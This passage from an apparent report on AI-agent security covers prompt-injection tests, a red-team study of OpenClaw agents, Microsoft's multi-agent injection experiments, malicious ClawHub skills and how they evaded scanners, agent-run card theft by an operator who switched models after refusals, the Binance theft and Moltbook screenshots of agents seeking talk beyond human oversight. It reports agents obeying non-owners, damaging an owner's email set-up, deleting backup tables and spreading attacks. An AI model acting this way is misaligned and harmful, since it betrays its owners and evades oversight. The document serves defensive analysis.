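On Gray Swan's tracker, Kimi and Nemotron, both open-weight models that anyone can download and run, did far worse than Google's models. Attackers' success rate on such a test can therefore range from about 2 per cent to more than 90, depending on which model an OpenClaw owner chooses. Even at 2 per cent, an attacker who targeted 10,000 agents would succeed against about 200, if that rate held outside the laboratory.

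Companies' own figures are hard to compare. A VentureBeat survey of safety documents from May 2026 found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of use and showed how they worsened with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score for known attacks on one kind of use, and Google published no injection results. Progress has been uneven even within one company. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* identifies a decline in how well Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked injections, although the model beat Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test.

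A test built from known attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained two copies of a small model to resist injections, one on 7,132 successful attacks and the other on 4,282. A different automated tool produced each set. The copy trained on more examples did worse against new attacks, which succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers attribute this to the tools mostly rewording a few tricks.

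They then rewarded an attack tool for finding new techniques and trained models on the results. Standard attacks now succeeded less than half a per cent of the time on average, Help Net Security reports, but attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still got through in up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks against leading models from every provider during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. These results are consistent with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

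### Confusion over who owns the agent

Some attackers don't hide their instructions but openly claim authorisation, for example by telling the agent "the owner approved this." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, even though it was the company's most robust model yet on an outside injection benchmark.

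*Agents of Chaos* contains the best-known examples. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that ran around the clock on separate virtual machines. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and long-term memory, and talked to their owners and other people on the chat service Discord.

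In one case, a researcher, Natalie, asked Ash, an agent belonging to her colleague Chris, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that a secret existed. Natalie then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. Ash reset its local email client and lost access to its mail, but did not reliably check whether the secret was gone.

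Natalie had no authority over Chris's agent and had planted no hidden text. She made requests in a conversation, and the agent damaged its owner's set-up to accommodate her. In other cases in the study, agents followed instructions from non-owners, agents disclosed sensitive information, and someone impersonated an owner. Judging authority by a display name has the same weakness as OpenClaw's contact checks, since senders can change what is checked.

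The study's original February version also has five cases in which attacks failed or agents stayed within limits. When an injection was sent to several agents at once, they identified it as a policy violation. Agents also declined to help forge emails and rejected a social engineering attempt. An agent with access to data through an approved interface refused to alter the underlying file directly. In the fifth case, agents discussed a suspicious request with each other.

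A failure rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because the researchers were looking for examples of what could go wrong and encouraged participants to cause trouble. They also gave the agents unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights. In a revised version, they state that this access departed from OpenClaw's defaults and that opening the agents to outsiders on Discord went against its security advice. That supports part of Steinberger's complaint about the study. Still, people do put agents in shared chats, and the confusion over ownership did not depend on administrator rights.

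### One message through six agents

An injection becomes more dangerous when the agent that obeys it can write to other agents. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted on a forum, exchanged private messages and traded goods. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated each agent every few minutes.

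In the simplest attack, a researcher sent one agent a message, presented as a game, asking it to return private data from its owner's wallet and pass the same instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message came back to the first agent after six steps and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered over 100 language model calls, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for.

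The message spread between agents much as a chain letter spreads between people, without any coordination among them. Each agent picked the next recipient only because the message contained an instruction to do so. The aim was the attacker's throughout, and no agent needed to share it or know what the others had done. Each would have behaved the same way if every other agent had been a plain mailbox.

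An instruction can also change as it passes from one agent to another. In another test, the attacker asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and report what it learned. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the second disclosed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The agents had no shared plan to steal the data, but a filter searching their messages for the attacker's wording would have found nothing.

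In a third attack, the attacker used three accounts to tell an agent about the same invented audit, and each account named the others as people who could confirm it. The attack worked on many agents. One added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives on every run, so the attack could also affect later runs.

The hardest case to classify began when an attacker got one agent to falsely accuse another of behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some with invented evidence. The agents responded to one another, which is part of what coordination requires. But a prominent thread that invites comment could produce the same pile-on without any common aim, and Microsoft Research attributes this one to a cycle of visibility, comments and votes.

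In a separate account, Microsoft contrasts these failures with an earlier marketplace test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injection, and notes that even GPT-5 struggled once agents were in a network. The comparison changes both the model and the setting, so it can't show how much the network itself weakened the agents.

Resistance to attacks also spread between agents. One agent on the platform wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and others later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some of these agents were new and had read the advice before they faced an attack.

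## Malicious add-ons in skill marketplaces

Owners install skills so that their agents will follow the instructions in them. An attacker who can persuade owners to install a malicious skill therefore does not need prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the owner only wanted the agent to read, such as a hotel's web page.

### From publisher to agent

Most OpenClaw owners get their skills from ClawHub. When attackers first targeted it in early 2026, publishing required only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News. A publisher uploads or links to a folder, which needs to contain only SKILL.md, the file that holds the instructions.

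Owners search the registry, read a skill's page and install the skill, which copies its folder to a place where the agent can use it. The agent then uses its own privileges to follow the skill's instructions and run any programs they call for (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*).

A skill for summarising spreadsheets only needs access to a spreadsheet, but if the agent can also read mail and run commands, the skill's author can write instructions that make it do both. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes this to the lack of isolation between a skill and the agent's authority. A malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, without stealing a password.

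Owners have little information for judging a skill. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026, nearly twice as many as in March. About 78 per cent had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills with readable text, 85 per cent mentioned at least one sensitive capability, most often running commands or using the network. Useful skills need these capabilities too, so the figure indicates how many skills need checking, not how many are dangerous. Popularity can also mislead. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), attackers have inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

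### When the instructions are the attack

Attackers have long targeted registries of ordinary software packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, by imitating popular names or taking over publishers' accounts. Unlike a malicious package, which relies on code, a skill can do harm through written instructions alone. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a skill for summarising a data file ends with an instruction to upload the file to an outside address for "validation", so antivirus software has no malicious program to find.

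VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a malicious skill that VirusTotal examined, named "Yahoo Finance". The skill contained almost no code, and none of the many antivirus programs that VirusTotal uses to check files flagged it. The set-up instructions told users to download a program from another site and run it, and that program was malware.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concludes that most are ordinary software supply-chain abuse in a new format. Two cases, however, depended on how agents work. In the first, a single use of a skill called project-init was enough to make every later session of the agent fetch and run the attacker's code. In the second, two skills described the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent", and a program rewrote the agent's own prompt. Readers of that agent's posts might attribute to the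 model ambitions that the skill's author had written.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited every skill on ClawHub in late January 2026 with help from his own OpenClaw agent. Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious. It attributed 335 of those to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as tools owners were already looking for, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers. Another 29 had names an owner might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line program. The documentation's "Prerequisites" section listed another program, openclaw-agent, that the skill supposedly needed.

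Windows users were told to download this program in a password-protected archive, which kept antivirus software from scanning its contents. Mac users were told to paste a command into the Terminal. Part of the command showed a plausible installer address. The rest, encoded to make it hard to read, fetched a script from the attackers' server. That script downloaded the malware, removed the marker that makes macOS check downloaded files, and ran the malware.

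On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows, the malware recorded keystrokes.

Accounts differ on who ran the command. Koi describes owners pasting it themselves. In the *Technical Advisory* from Bitdefender, another security company, the agent shows its owner a false error message and a command that supposedly fixes it. Unit 42 reports that some skills contained instructions for the agent to run the command itself, which would work only if the agent had permission to run commands. All three accounts could be true of different skills.

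The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two contained a working program for searching prediction markets, with a hidden backdoor that opened when the owner ran a search. One posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's file of secret keys to an outside site. The remaining three used a different fake installer, but its Mac version contacted the same server as ClawHavoc, so that campaign may have included slightly more than 335 skills.

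Security companies call ClawHavoc "coordinated" because its skills shared servers, wording and methods. A group of people, or perhaps one person with many accounts, chose the targets and wrote the instructions. The agents followed these instructions or passed them on to their owners, and no infected agent had to contact another. Bitdefender saw one account add a new malicious skill every few minutes and took this as a sign of an automated upload script.

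### Why the audits disagree

On 16 February, Koi updated its count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled since the first count, but their share of the total had fallen from about 12 per cent to about 8. The share fell because only about 6 per cent of the skills added in that time were malicious (483, compared with more than 7,000 others). The malicious share of skills still online may have been lower, because Koi had given ClawHub its first list for removal and the 824 may include skills that were already gone.

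Other audits from the same weeks gave higher figures. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* put the malicious share at around 17 per cent in the first week of February, and the company's later advisory counted almost 900 malicious skills, or nearly 20 per cent. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the Chinese security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 to a single account.

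Audits disagree partly because attackers republished the same skill under many names and auditors counted the copies differently. *Technical Report* (2026), which has 76 manually confirmed cases, counts a skill again whenever it appears under a new name or author. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, 193 remained, and they could confirm malicious intent in 148 of those. A count in the high hundreds can therefore represent far fewer distinct attacks.

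Later audits found far lower rates. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May. The registry's automated review had classified 206 of them as malicious. Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* describes a scan that grew from 60,000 skills in March to nearly 900,000 in May, far more than ClawHub held.

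| Date in 2026 | Source | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| First week of February | Bitdefender | Not stated | Not stated | About 17% |
| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| March | Paubox | 60,000 | About 600 | About 1% |
| May | Paubox | Nearly 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

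The 0.3 per cent figure for ClawHub covers only the skills that remained public after months of blocking and removals, so it doesn't contradict the early audits. It is also based on a language model's classifications, which people had not checked.

The much-quoted figure of about 26 per cent is the share of community skills with security vulnerabilities, not the share that are malicious. It comes from an audit by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Koc and colleagues give the sample as 31,132 skills. A vulnerability may be a mistake, such as leaving a password in the code or giving a program more access than it needs. It harms the skill's owner only if someone exploits it, whereas a malicious skill is designed to harm its user.

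Careless and malicious skills can look alike from the outside. Koc and colleagues describe a tool for controlling Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that could also take commands through Telegram without clear access control or proper disclosure. ClawHub's review marked it "suspicious", as it did 37.8 per cent of all skills. The label means an owner should look more closely before trusting the skill, so counting every suspicious skill as malicious would greatly exaggerate the number of attacks.

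### How the campaigns changed

ClawHub at first relied on a report button, and hid a skill by default once more than three different users had reported it. In February, ClawHub also began sending skills to VirusTotal, which checks them with antivirus programs and a language model. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub approved skills that looked harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned all skills daily.

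Attackers soon turned to the comments on skill pages, which the scan did not cover. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) reports that they posted fake troubleshooting tips under popular legitimate skills, including those for Trello and Slack. The command suggested in these comments installed Atomic Stealer. Xiong and Zhang, who had been using ClawHub comments as data, found that the site's pages no longer displayed them by June.

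Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two were aimed at users of the trading site TradingView and used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, but with a new server and new malware. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of these two and gave no verdict on the other.

A third skill, omnicogg, had a malicious command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files. Another company, JFrog, had exposed this skill in March, but owners could still download it in mid-May, and the ClawHavoc server it used was still running.

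The last two skills made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks and brokerages for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any financial question, and to recommend those products through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and a scan of the installed skill would not detect the change.

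The other, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool controlled by its operator. The operator would buy a new token at a low price before the agents received any, then launch it to the public, who might mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this coordinated execution. The agents would have acted together because they had installed the same instructions, while the operator designed the scheme and decided when to buy.

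After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

### What scanners catch and miss

In June, ClawHub added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared it with VirusTotal and a set of fixed rules. Together, the three methods flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468 of them. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. SkillSpector did better on the "suspicious" group and flagged about three quarters of it, because it checks for excessive authority and misleading descriptions rather than known malware.

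Agreement between scanners doesn't show whether they are right, so Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers examine 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught an estimated 61 per cent of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, compared with 25 per cent for VirusTotal and 22 per cent for the fixed rules. The reviewers were looking for any serious concern, not only malice, and the sample came from the 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly.

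Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills in late 2026. The fixed rules caught 7.4 per cent of the malicious skills but never blocked a harmless one. SkillSpector caught between 69 and 94 per cent, depending on the language model behind it, and a scanner from Tencent that ClawHub also uses caught between 80 and 88 per cent. The best overall performer was skill-vetter, a free tool that none of the marketplaces they studied had adopted. It caught 93 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones.

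Even that error rate produces mostly false warnings when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, roughly the rate ClawHub's own review found in May. A detector as accurate as skill-vetter would catch 28 of them but also flag about 630 harmless skills, so around 96 per cent of its warnings would be wrong. SkillSpector warned against installing 45.8 per cent of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected. Owners who see that warning on nearly half of skills may well stop reading it.

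Many false alarms came from actions that are suspicious in some skills but normal in others. For example, one detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending a secret key over the internet, but the skill was sending the key to the service that had issued it in order to log in.

Scanning skills at publication also misses those that become malicious later. In August, Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. Attackers published clean copies of real skills, waited for them to gain users, then added instructions for stealing passwords and keys. Vercel and GitHub removed the malicious skills within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, but users had to delete installed copies themselves. Zenity, which sells security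 products for agents, recommends running each skill in a sandbox with false passwords to see what it does, and offers a free service for this.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) covers a campaign that AIR Security described on 26 November. Since July, attackers had published "improved" versions of popular skills for programming agents, bundled with a genuine Notepad++ updater that loaded their malware. One was still on skills.sh with a "PASS" from each of three independent audits.

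### Evidence of victims and losses

There is strong evidence that attackers published these skills, but little evidence of what they stole. Koi, Bitdefender and Unit 42 don't identify any owner who lost money or give a total for losses. Victims may be hard to find because Atomic Stealer runs in the background, and someone whose wallet is emptied weeks later may never connect the theft to a skill.

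Download figures are a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Zenity found one malicious skill with more than 250,000 installations and a family of skills with over 1.7 million, but it warned that the larger figure counts downloads, not separate victims. One person can install a skill several times, and an owner who installed a ClawHavoc skill could have ignored its false prerequisite.

There is some evidence of real victims. Bitdefender noticed that a GitHub account created in 2016 had published both clean and malicious skills, and concluded that someone had probably hijacked it. AIR Security found the November malware in 487 public code repositories. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attackers had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to those 20. The token's owner was certainly compromised, but the thief may not have used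 a skill to get the token.

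## Theft and scams carried out with or against agents

A malicious skill turns an agent against its owner, but agents are also involved in thefts from people who have never installed such a skill. A criminal can use agents as cheap labour, or deceive or hijack someone else's agent. A promoter may not need an agent at all if people will invest on the strength of a story about agents. Better protection for agents would help in some of these cases, but it would not protect a shop from an attacker who uses their own agents.

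### Agents as criminal labour

The most detailed record of agents being used for theft comes from a server that the security company Gambit recovered. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who attacked online shops from July until at least late September. The server held stolen data, attack tools and logs, so Gambit could see what the operator typed and what the agents did.

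The operator ran three open-source programs called Strix, Cairn and Hermes. Hermes works much like OpenClaw, with a memory, skills, scheduled jobs and a persona, here titled "SOUL - Red Team Operator". Of its 121 skills, 78 were for attacks. The table combines Sela's account with a description of how the operator chose targets, which comes from *KI-Agenten* (2026) on the German retail news site etailment.

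| Stage | The operator | The agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing shops | Filtered a ranking of popular shopping sites, leaving out those on standard shop software | Received the remaining sites as targets |
| Finding weaknesses | Set up the scans | Strix probed the sites and wrote reports |
| Breaking in | Set an aim, such as administrator access | Cairn chose its own route and kept trying for hours |
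| Stealing card data | Gave short follow-up orders | Hermes helped to plant code, copy data and remove traces |

The operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, an average of about 7.5 per session. Most were a few words of Chinese, such as "read the vulnerability report and start". Strix did 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours by running several scans at once.

Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Gambit could examine only 48 of the projects because the other 57 had been deleted. Two companies lost the details of at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards. Of these, 79 per cent were issued in the United States, according to @IT's Japanese report on the campaign, *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担*.

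The stolen data on the server is strong evidence of the card theft. The number of compromised companies is less certain, because the count relies partly on the agents' own reports of success. Gambit accepted the reports it could not check because those it could check were mostly accurate and the logs showed matching responses from the victims' servers. Published figures for skimmers (code in a checkout page that copies card details as customers type them) also differ. According to Sela's summary, the operator installed them on the sites of five companies, while @IT reports that Gambit confirmed them at 19. The figures may reflect different periods or standards of proof.

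The "$25 a company" in Sela's title is the average cost of 101 completed scans, not the price of a break-in. The scans ranged from $3.13 to $79.31, and @IT points out that the average leaves out later work and infrastructure. Gambit puts the total AI model bill at between $12,000 and $18,000 over about seven weeks. Dividing that by 27 companies gives roughly $440 to $670 each, but this is probably too high, because the 27 break-ins took place in six days and the campaign affected at least tens of other companies. Even the higher figure is much less than a person would charge for weeks of skilled work.

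Card skimming was common before this campaign. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* counts more than 10,500 skimmer infections active that year. @IT mentions just over 100 infected sites linked to the Gambit case, equal to about 1 per cent of that total. The agents made an established crime cheaper to carry out and let one operator attack many shops at once.

They also did damage that brought the operator no obvious benefit. At a bicycle retailer, an agent tried to delete the working tables it had made in the shop's database. Its clean-up rule was too broad and matched any table with "Backup" in its name, among others, so it deleted 180 tables, including some of the administrators' backups.

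The three agents coordinated in a limited sense. Hermes directed the campaign, and Cairn used some of Strix's reports as starting points, but the operator had assigned each agent its role and set the goal. A single agent working through the same list of shops could still have stolen cards, but it would have been slower.

The operator's choice of models shows a limit of safeguards. Hermes used Claude Opus 4.6 after newer models refused its requests, and the other two programs ran on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to etailment, Anthropic reportedly took countermeasures. An AI company can refuse requests or close accounts on its own service, but its threat reports will miss much of a campaign that runs on other companies' models.

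The best-known case from those threat reports concerned espionage, not theft. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic identified a campaign in 2025 against about 30 organisations and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers combined Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with open-source security testing tools. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That estimate covers the hands-on part of the intrusions, so it is weak evidence about who chose the targets or decided what the stolen information was for.

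There is weaker evidence that agents run whole scams, from finding a victim to collecting the money. In *AI gone wild*, a post for the consumer-security company Gen, Corrons describes agents that could win a victim's trust over several days and switch to a cloned voice when a phone call would work better. Corrons considers this plausible with existing technology but doesn't identify any gang that has done it.

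### Scams aimed at other people's agents

A scammer who targets someone else's agent has to get it to do something that helps the scam, such as running a command or revealing a wallet. Moltbook was an obvious place to try this because agents there read posts from strangers.

Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook so you don’t have to* describes how a researcher at the security company joined the platform in February 2026 with accounts posing as agents. The researcher's second post drew three immediate replies, all spam. One invited the supposed agent to join a church by running an installation command. Another asked it to share a cryptocurrency wallet to win a bet, and the third promoted a bot marketplace that the agent could explore by running a different command.

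The researcher also tried to get information from other accounts. Several gave their owners' first names or hobbies, and one mentioned cameras in a chicken coop. Requests for agents to describe their computers or run a command had "minimal success" but did produce some information. Tenable saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in bulk. Some of the replies may have come from people posing as agents.

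Tenable reports no stolen money from these attempts, but they show that scams need little change to target agents. An agent with permission to run commands can, in one step, run an unfamiliar command that a person might hesitate to paste, and it may do so while its owner is asleep.

Corrons reports that, in a test of an agent platform, Gen's researchers gave an email-reading agent manipulated text, and it ran system commands, sent out data and destroyed files. The researchers did not exploit a software flaw or change the platform's usual configuration. But Corrons does not name the platform or the model, or say how many attempts failed. Models differ widely in their resistance to prompt injection, so without these details the test shows only that such an attack can work.

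If agents can make payments, an attacker could steal money directly instead of having to find valuable data and sell it. In a hypothetical example from Mastercard, an agent comparing hotels in Boston reads a web page with hidden instructions and transfers a large sum to an unknown wallet. The mechanism is the same as in the theft of the packing list. Mastercard uses the example to explain the risk, and it is not evidence that any agent has paid a thief this way.

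Microsoft's experiments come closer to measuring the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every injection in a simulated marketplace, but other models gave in on the company's internal platform, so a good result in one shop does not guarantee safe behaviour in another. (Some owners also give agents access to their bank accounts, where a costly mistake needs no fraudster.)

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

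Attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, in the largest theft in which attackers reportedly misused a victim's own AI tool. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reconstructs the attack from Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. The company's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. By then the attackers knew his role and the names of his colleagues.

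In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a real job-hunting site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

On 20 October, the attackers used an internal Binance AI tool from the second engineer's computer to take control of two more engineers' computers, including that of the engineer they had targeted in June. His computer held a token that let him deploy software. Nine days later, they used that access to reach the service that approves transactions from Binance's wallets and had it authorise a program under their control.

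Most of the money had moved to other blockchains within about 20 minutes, according to The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026). Companies that issue or handle cryptocurrency eventually froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. Freezing stops the thieves from moving the money but does not return it to Binance, which replaced customers' losses with its own funds. By early December its emergency fund for users held $500 million, half its target, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026).

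People have disagreed about how much AI contributed to the theft. The day after it happened, two specialists quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. But they spoke before Binance disclosed the step involving its internal tool, so their comments don't settle the question.

The June engineer wanted an AI coding tool, but a tampered installer infected his computer, and that could have happened with any popular software. Binance caught that infection, and the attackers needed the fake job interview to get back in. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, goes much further than these facts support by blaming "vibe coding", which means letting a model write most of a program.

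Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a narrower account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that only the use of the victim's AI tool was new. The fake recruiter, malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permission to deploy software were all familiar, he says, and "none of it required a model".

Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, gives AI a larger role. In The National's *Binance founder suggests security complacency before $6.3bn hack* (2026), he says the attackers used it to speed up their analysis of the company's systems and may have targeted at least 1,000 employees. This need not contradict Segal, since AI can speed up work that people can also do. But Zhao does not say how he knows, and an attack sped up by AI may reflect less badly on the company he founded. He did, however, call the theft preventable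 and admit that Binance had become complacent.

The laundering is another possible sign of AI, but it is poor evidence that a language model was involved. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, quotes the analysis company Chainalysis, which inferred from thousands of rapid transactions that the thieves were using automation. An ordinary script can also send thousands of transactions.

The internal tool is still the best reason to count the Binance incident as an attack on an agent, but it is a weak one. Accounts of the incident report do not explain what the tool could do or whether it was an agent. The attackers may have tricked it, or just used it under the identity of the engineer whose computer they controlled. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says they exploited a "flaw" in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes refers only to "compromised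 internal AI tooling".

Without the tool, the attackers would have needed another way to reach the two engineers' computers, and it is unknown whether they had one. The theft also depended on a token that could deploy software and a service that would approve enormous transfers, both of which would have been dangerous in a company with no AI. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (2026) reports that Binance's repairs covered internal AI tools and access controls as well as the wallet system, so the company clearly thought the tool mattered enough to fix.

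### Selling a story about agents

MOLT, a cryptocurrency token named after Moltbook, rose more than 1,800 per cent in a day around the site's launch in early 2026. Only people who owned the token before the rise and sold near the top could have made that gain.

The earliest buyers were well placed to profit, as was the token's creator if they had kept a share of the supply. Trading services that charge a fee on each sale can earn money whether the price rises or falls. A person who bought at the peak could profit only if somebody else paid more. A fall of about 95 per cent from the peak would return the price to its starting level.

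MOLT's price could rise simply because people found Moltbook exciting and expected others to pay more for a token associated with it, even if agents neither traded the token nor cooperated in any way. Anyone who held MOLT therefore had a reason to make the agents on the site look remarkable, and could post there without owning an agent, as Tenable's researcher did. This motive does not prove that any holder acted on it, and the price rise does not show that the token's creators intended to defraud buyers.

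Agents were meant to put in the money in the letssendit scheme on ClawHub, whereas with MOLT they were mainly a talking point.

Corrons describes a more direct sales pitch, which he calls a "hype-to-scam pipeline". A promoter claims that someone is making thousands of dollars a day with an agent and shows a screenshot of the supposed earnings. The promoter usually attributes the money to guaranteed arbitrage, meaning a riskless profit from price differences between markets. Promoters combined certainty and urgency in this way long before agents existed, but an agent makes the promise easier to believe because it would supposedly do all the work for the customer. Promoters can also use agents to write and test many versions of the pitch.

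### What fraud figures can show

Official fraud statistics do not appear to count crimes involving agents separately. The closest substitute from an international body is *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the entry, thieves used AI to help steal more than $600 million in cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. It covers deepfakes, automated searches for weaknesses and AI-assisted deception, but does not give separate losses for each. An AI system wrote the summary, and the monitor carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view.

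Industry figures are more detailed but harder to interpret. BeInCrypto's *AI Is Now Both the Weapon and the Shield in Crypto’s Fraud War* cites Chainalysis's estimate that scam operations using AI earn an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times as much as traditional ones. It also reports that 76 per cent of AI-driven scams are in the top quarter for scale and severity, compared with the 25 per cent or so expected if AI use were unrelated to either.

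The connection between AI use and larger scams could run in either direction. AI may help scammers reach more people, or large, well-funded gangs may be more likely to use it. Investigators may also look more closely at big cases and so find AI there more often. The estimate covers tools such as face-swapping programs and chatbots, so a gang that used a model only to translate its messages could count as "AI-driven" even if it used no agent.

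Figures for prevented fraud have a different weakness because they estimate losses that nobody can observe directly. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) reports Binance's claim that it protected $1.98 billion from 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026. That is the company's own estimate of what its customers would have lost without its protection, and it does not show how many of the attempts came from agents.

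A single decision about what to include can change these totals greatly. Adding the Binance theft to the OECD monitor's $600 million figure, because the attackers used an internal AI tool for one step, would raise the total more than tenfold.

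## Fake accounts and false stories spread through agents

Agents also spread false stories that, unlike scams, take no money or passwords from the people who believe them. Disinformation is a falsehood that someone spreads to deceive, but a language model can also produce a falsehood that nobody intended, because it writes text that suits its prompt whether or not the events in it happened. Brown (2026), in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, quotes an owner whose agent posted an anecdote about a conversation with "its human". The conversation never took place, but the post looked like a typical one from Reddit, the discussion site that Moltbook resembles.

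An agent's owner can spread a false story without writing it or knowing that it is false. For example, an owner might tell an agent to write a post about the agent's secret life that will get upvotes, and never read the result. The model might generate a story about a plot against humans, other agents might reply as if it were real, and someone who sees the thread might share a screenshot in good faith. Nobody chose that particular falsehood, but the owner set up an agent that was likely to produce one and gained from the attention.

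### The viral Moltbook screenshots

At the end of January 2026, screenshots from Moltbook spread across X. In one, an agent proposed a language that only agents could understand, so they could talk without human oversight. Another agent asked why agents communicated in English at all, and a third called for private spaces away from human observers. Many readers took these as signs that agents had begun to conspire.

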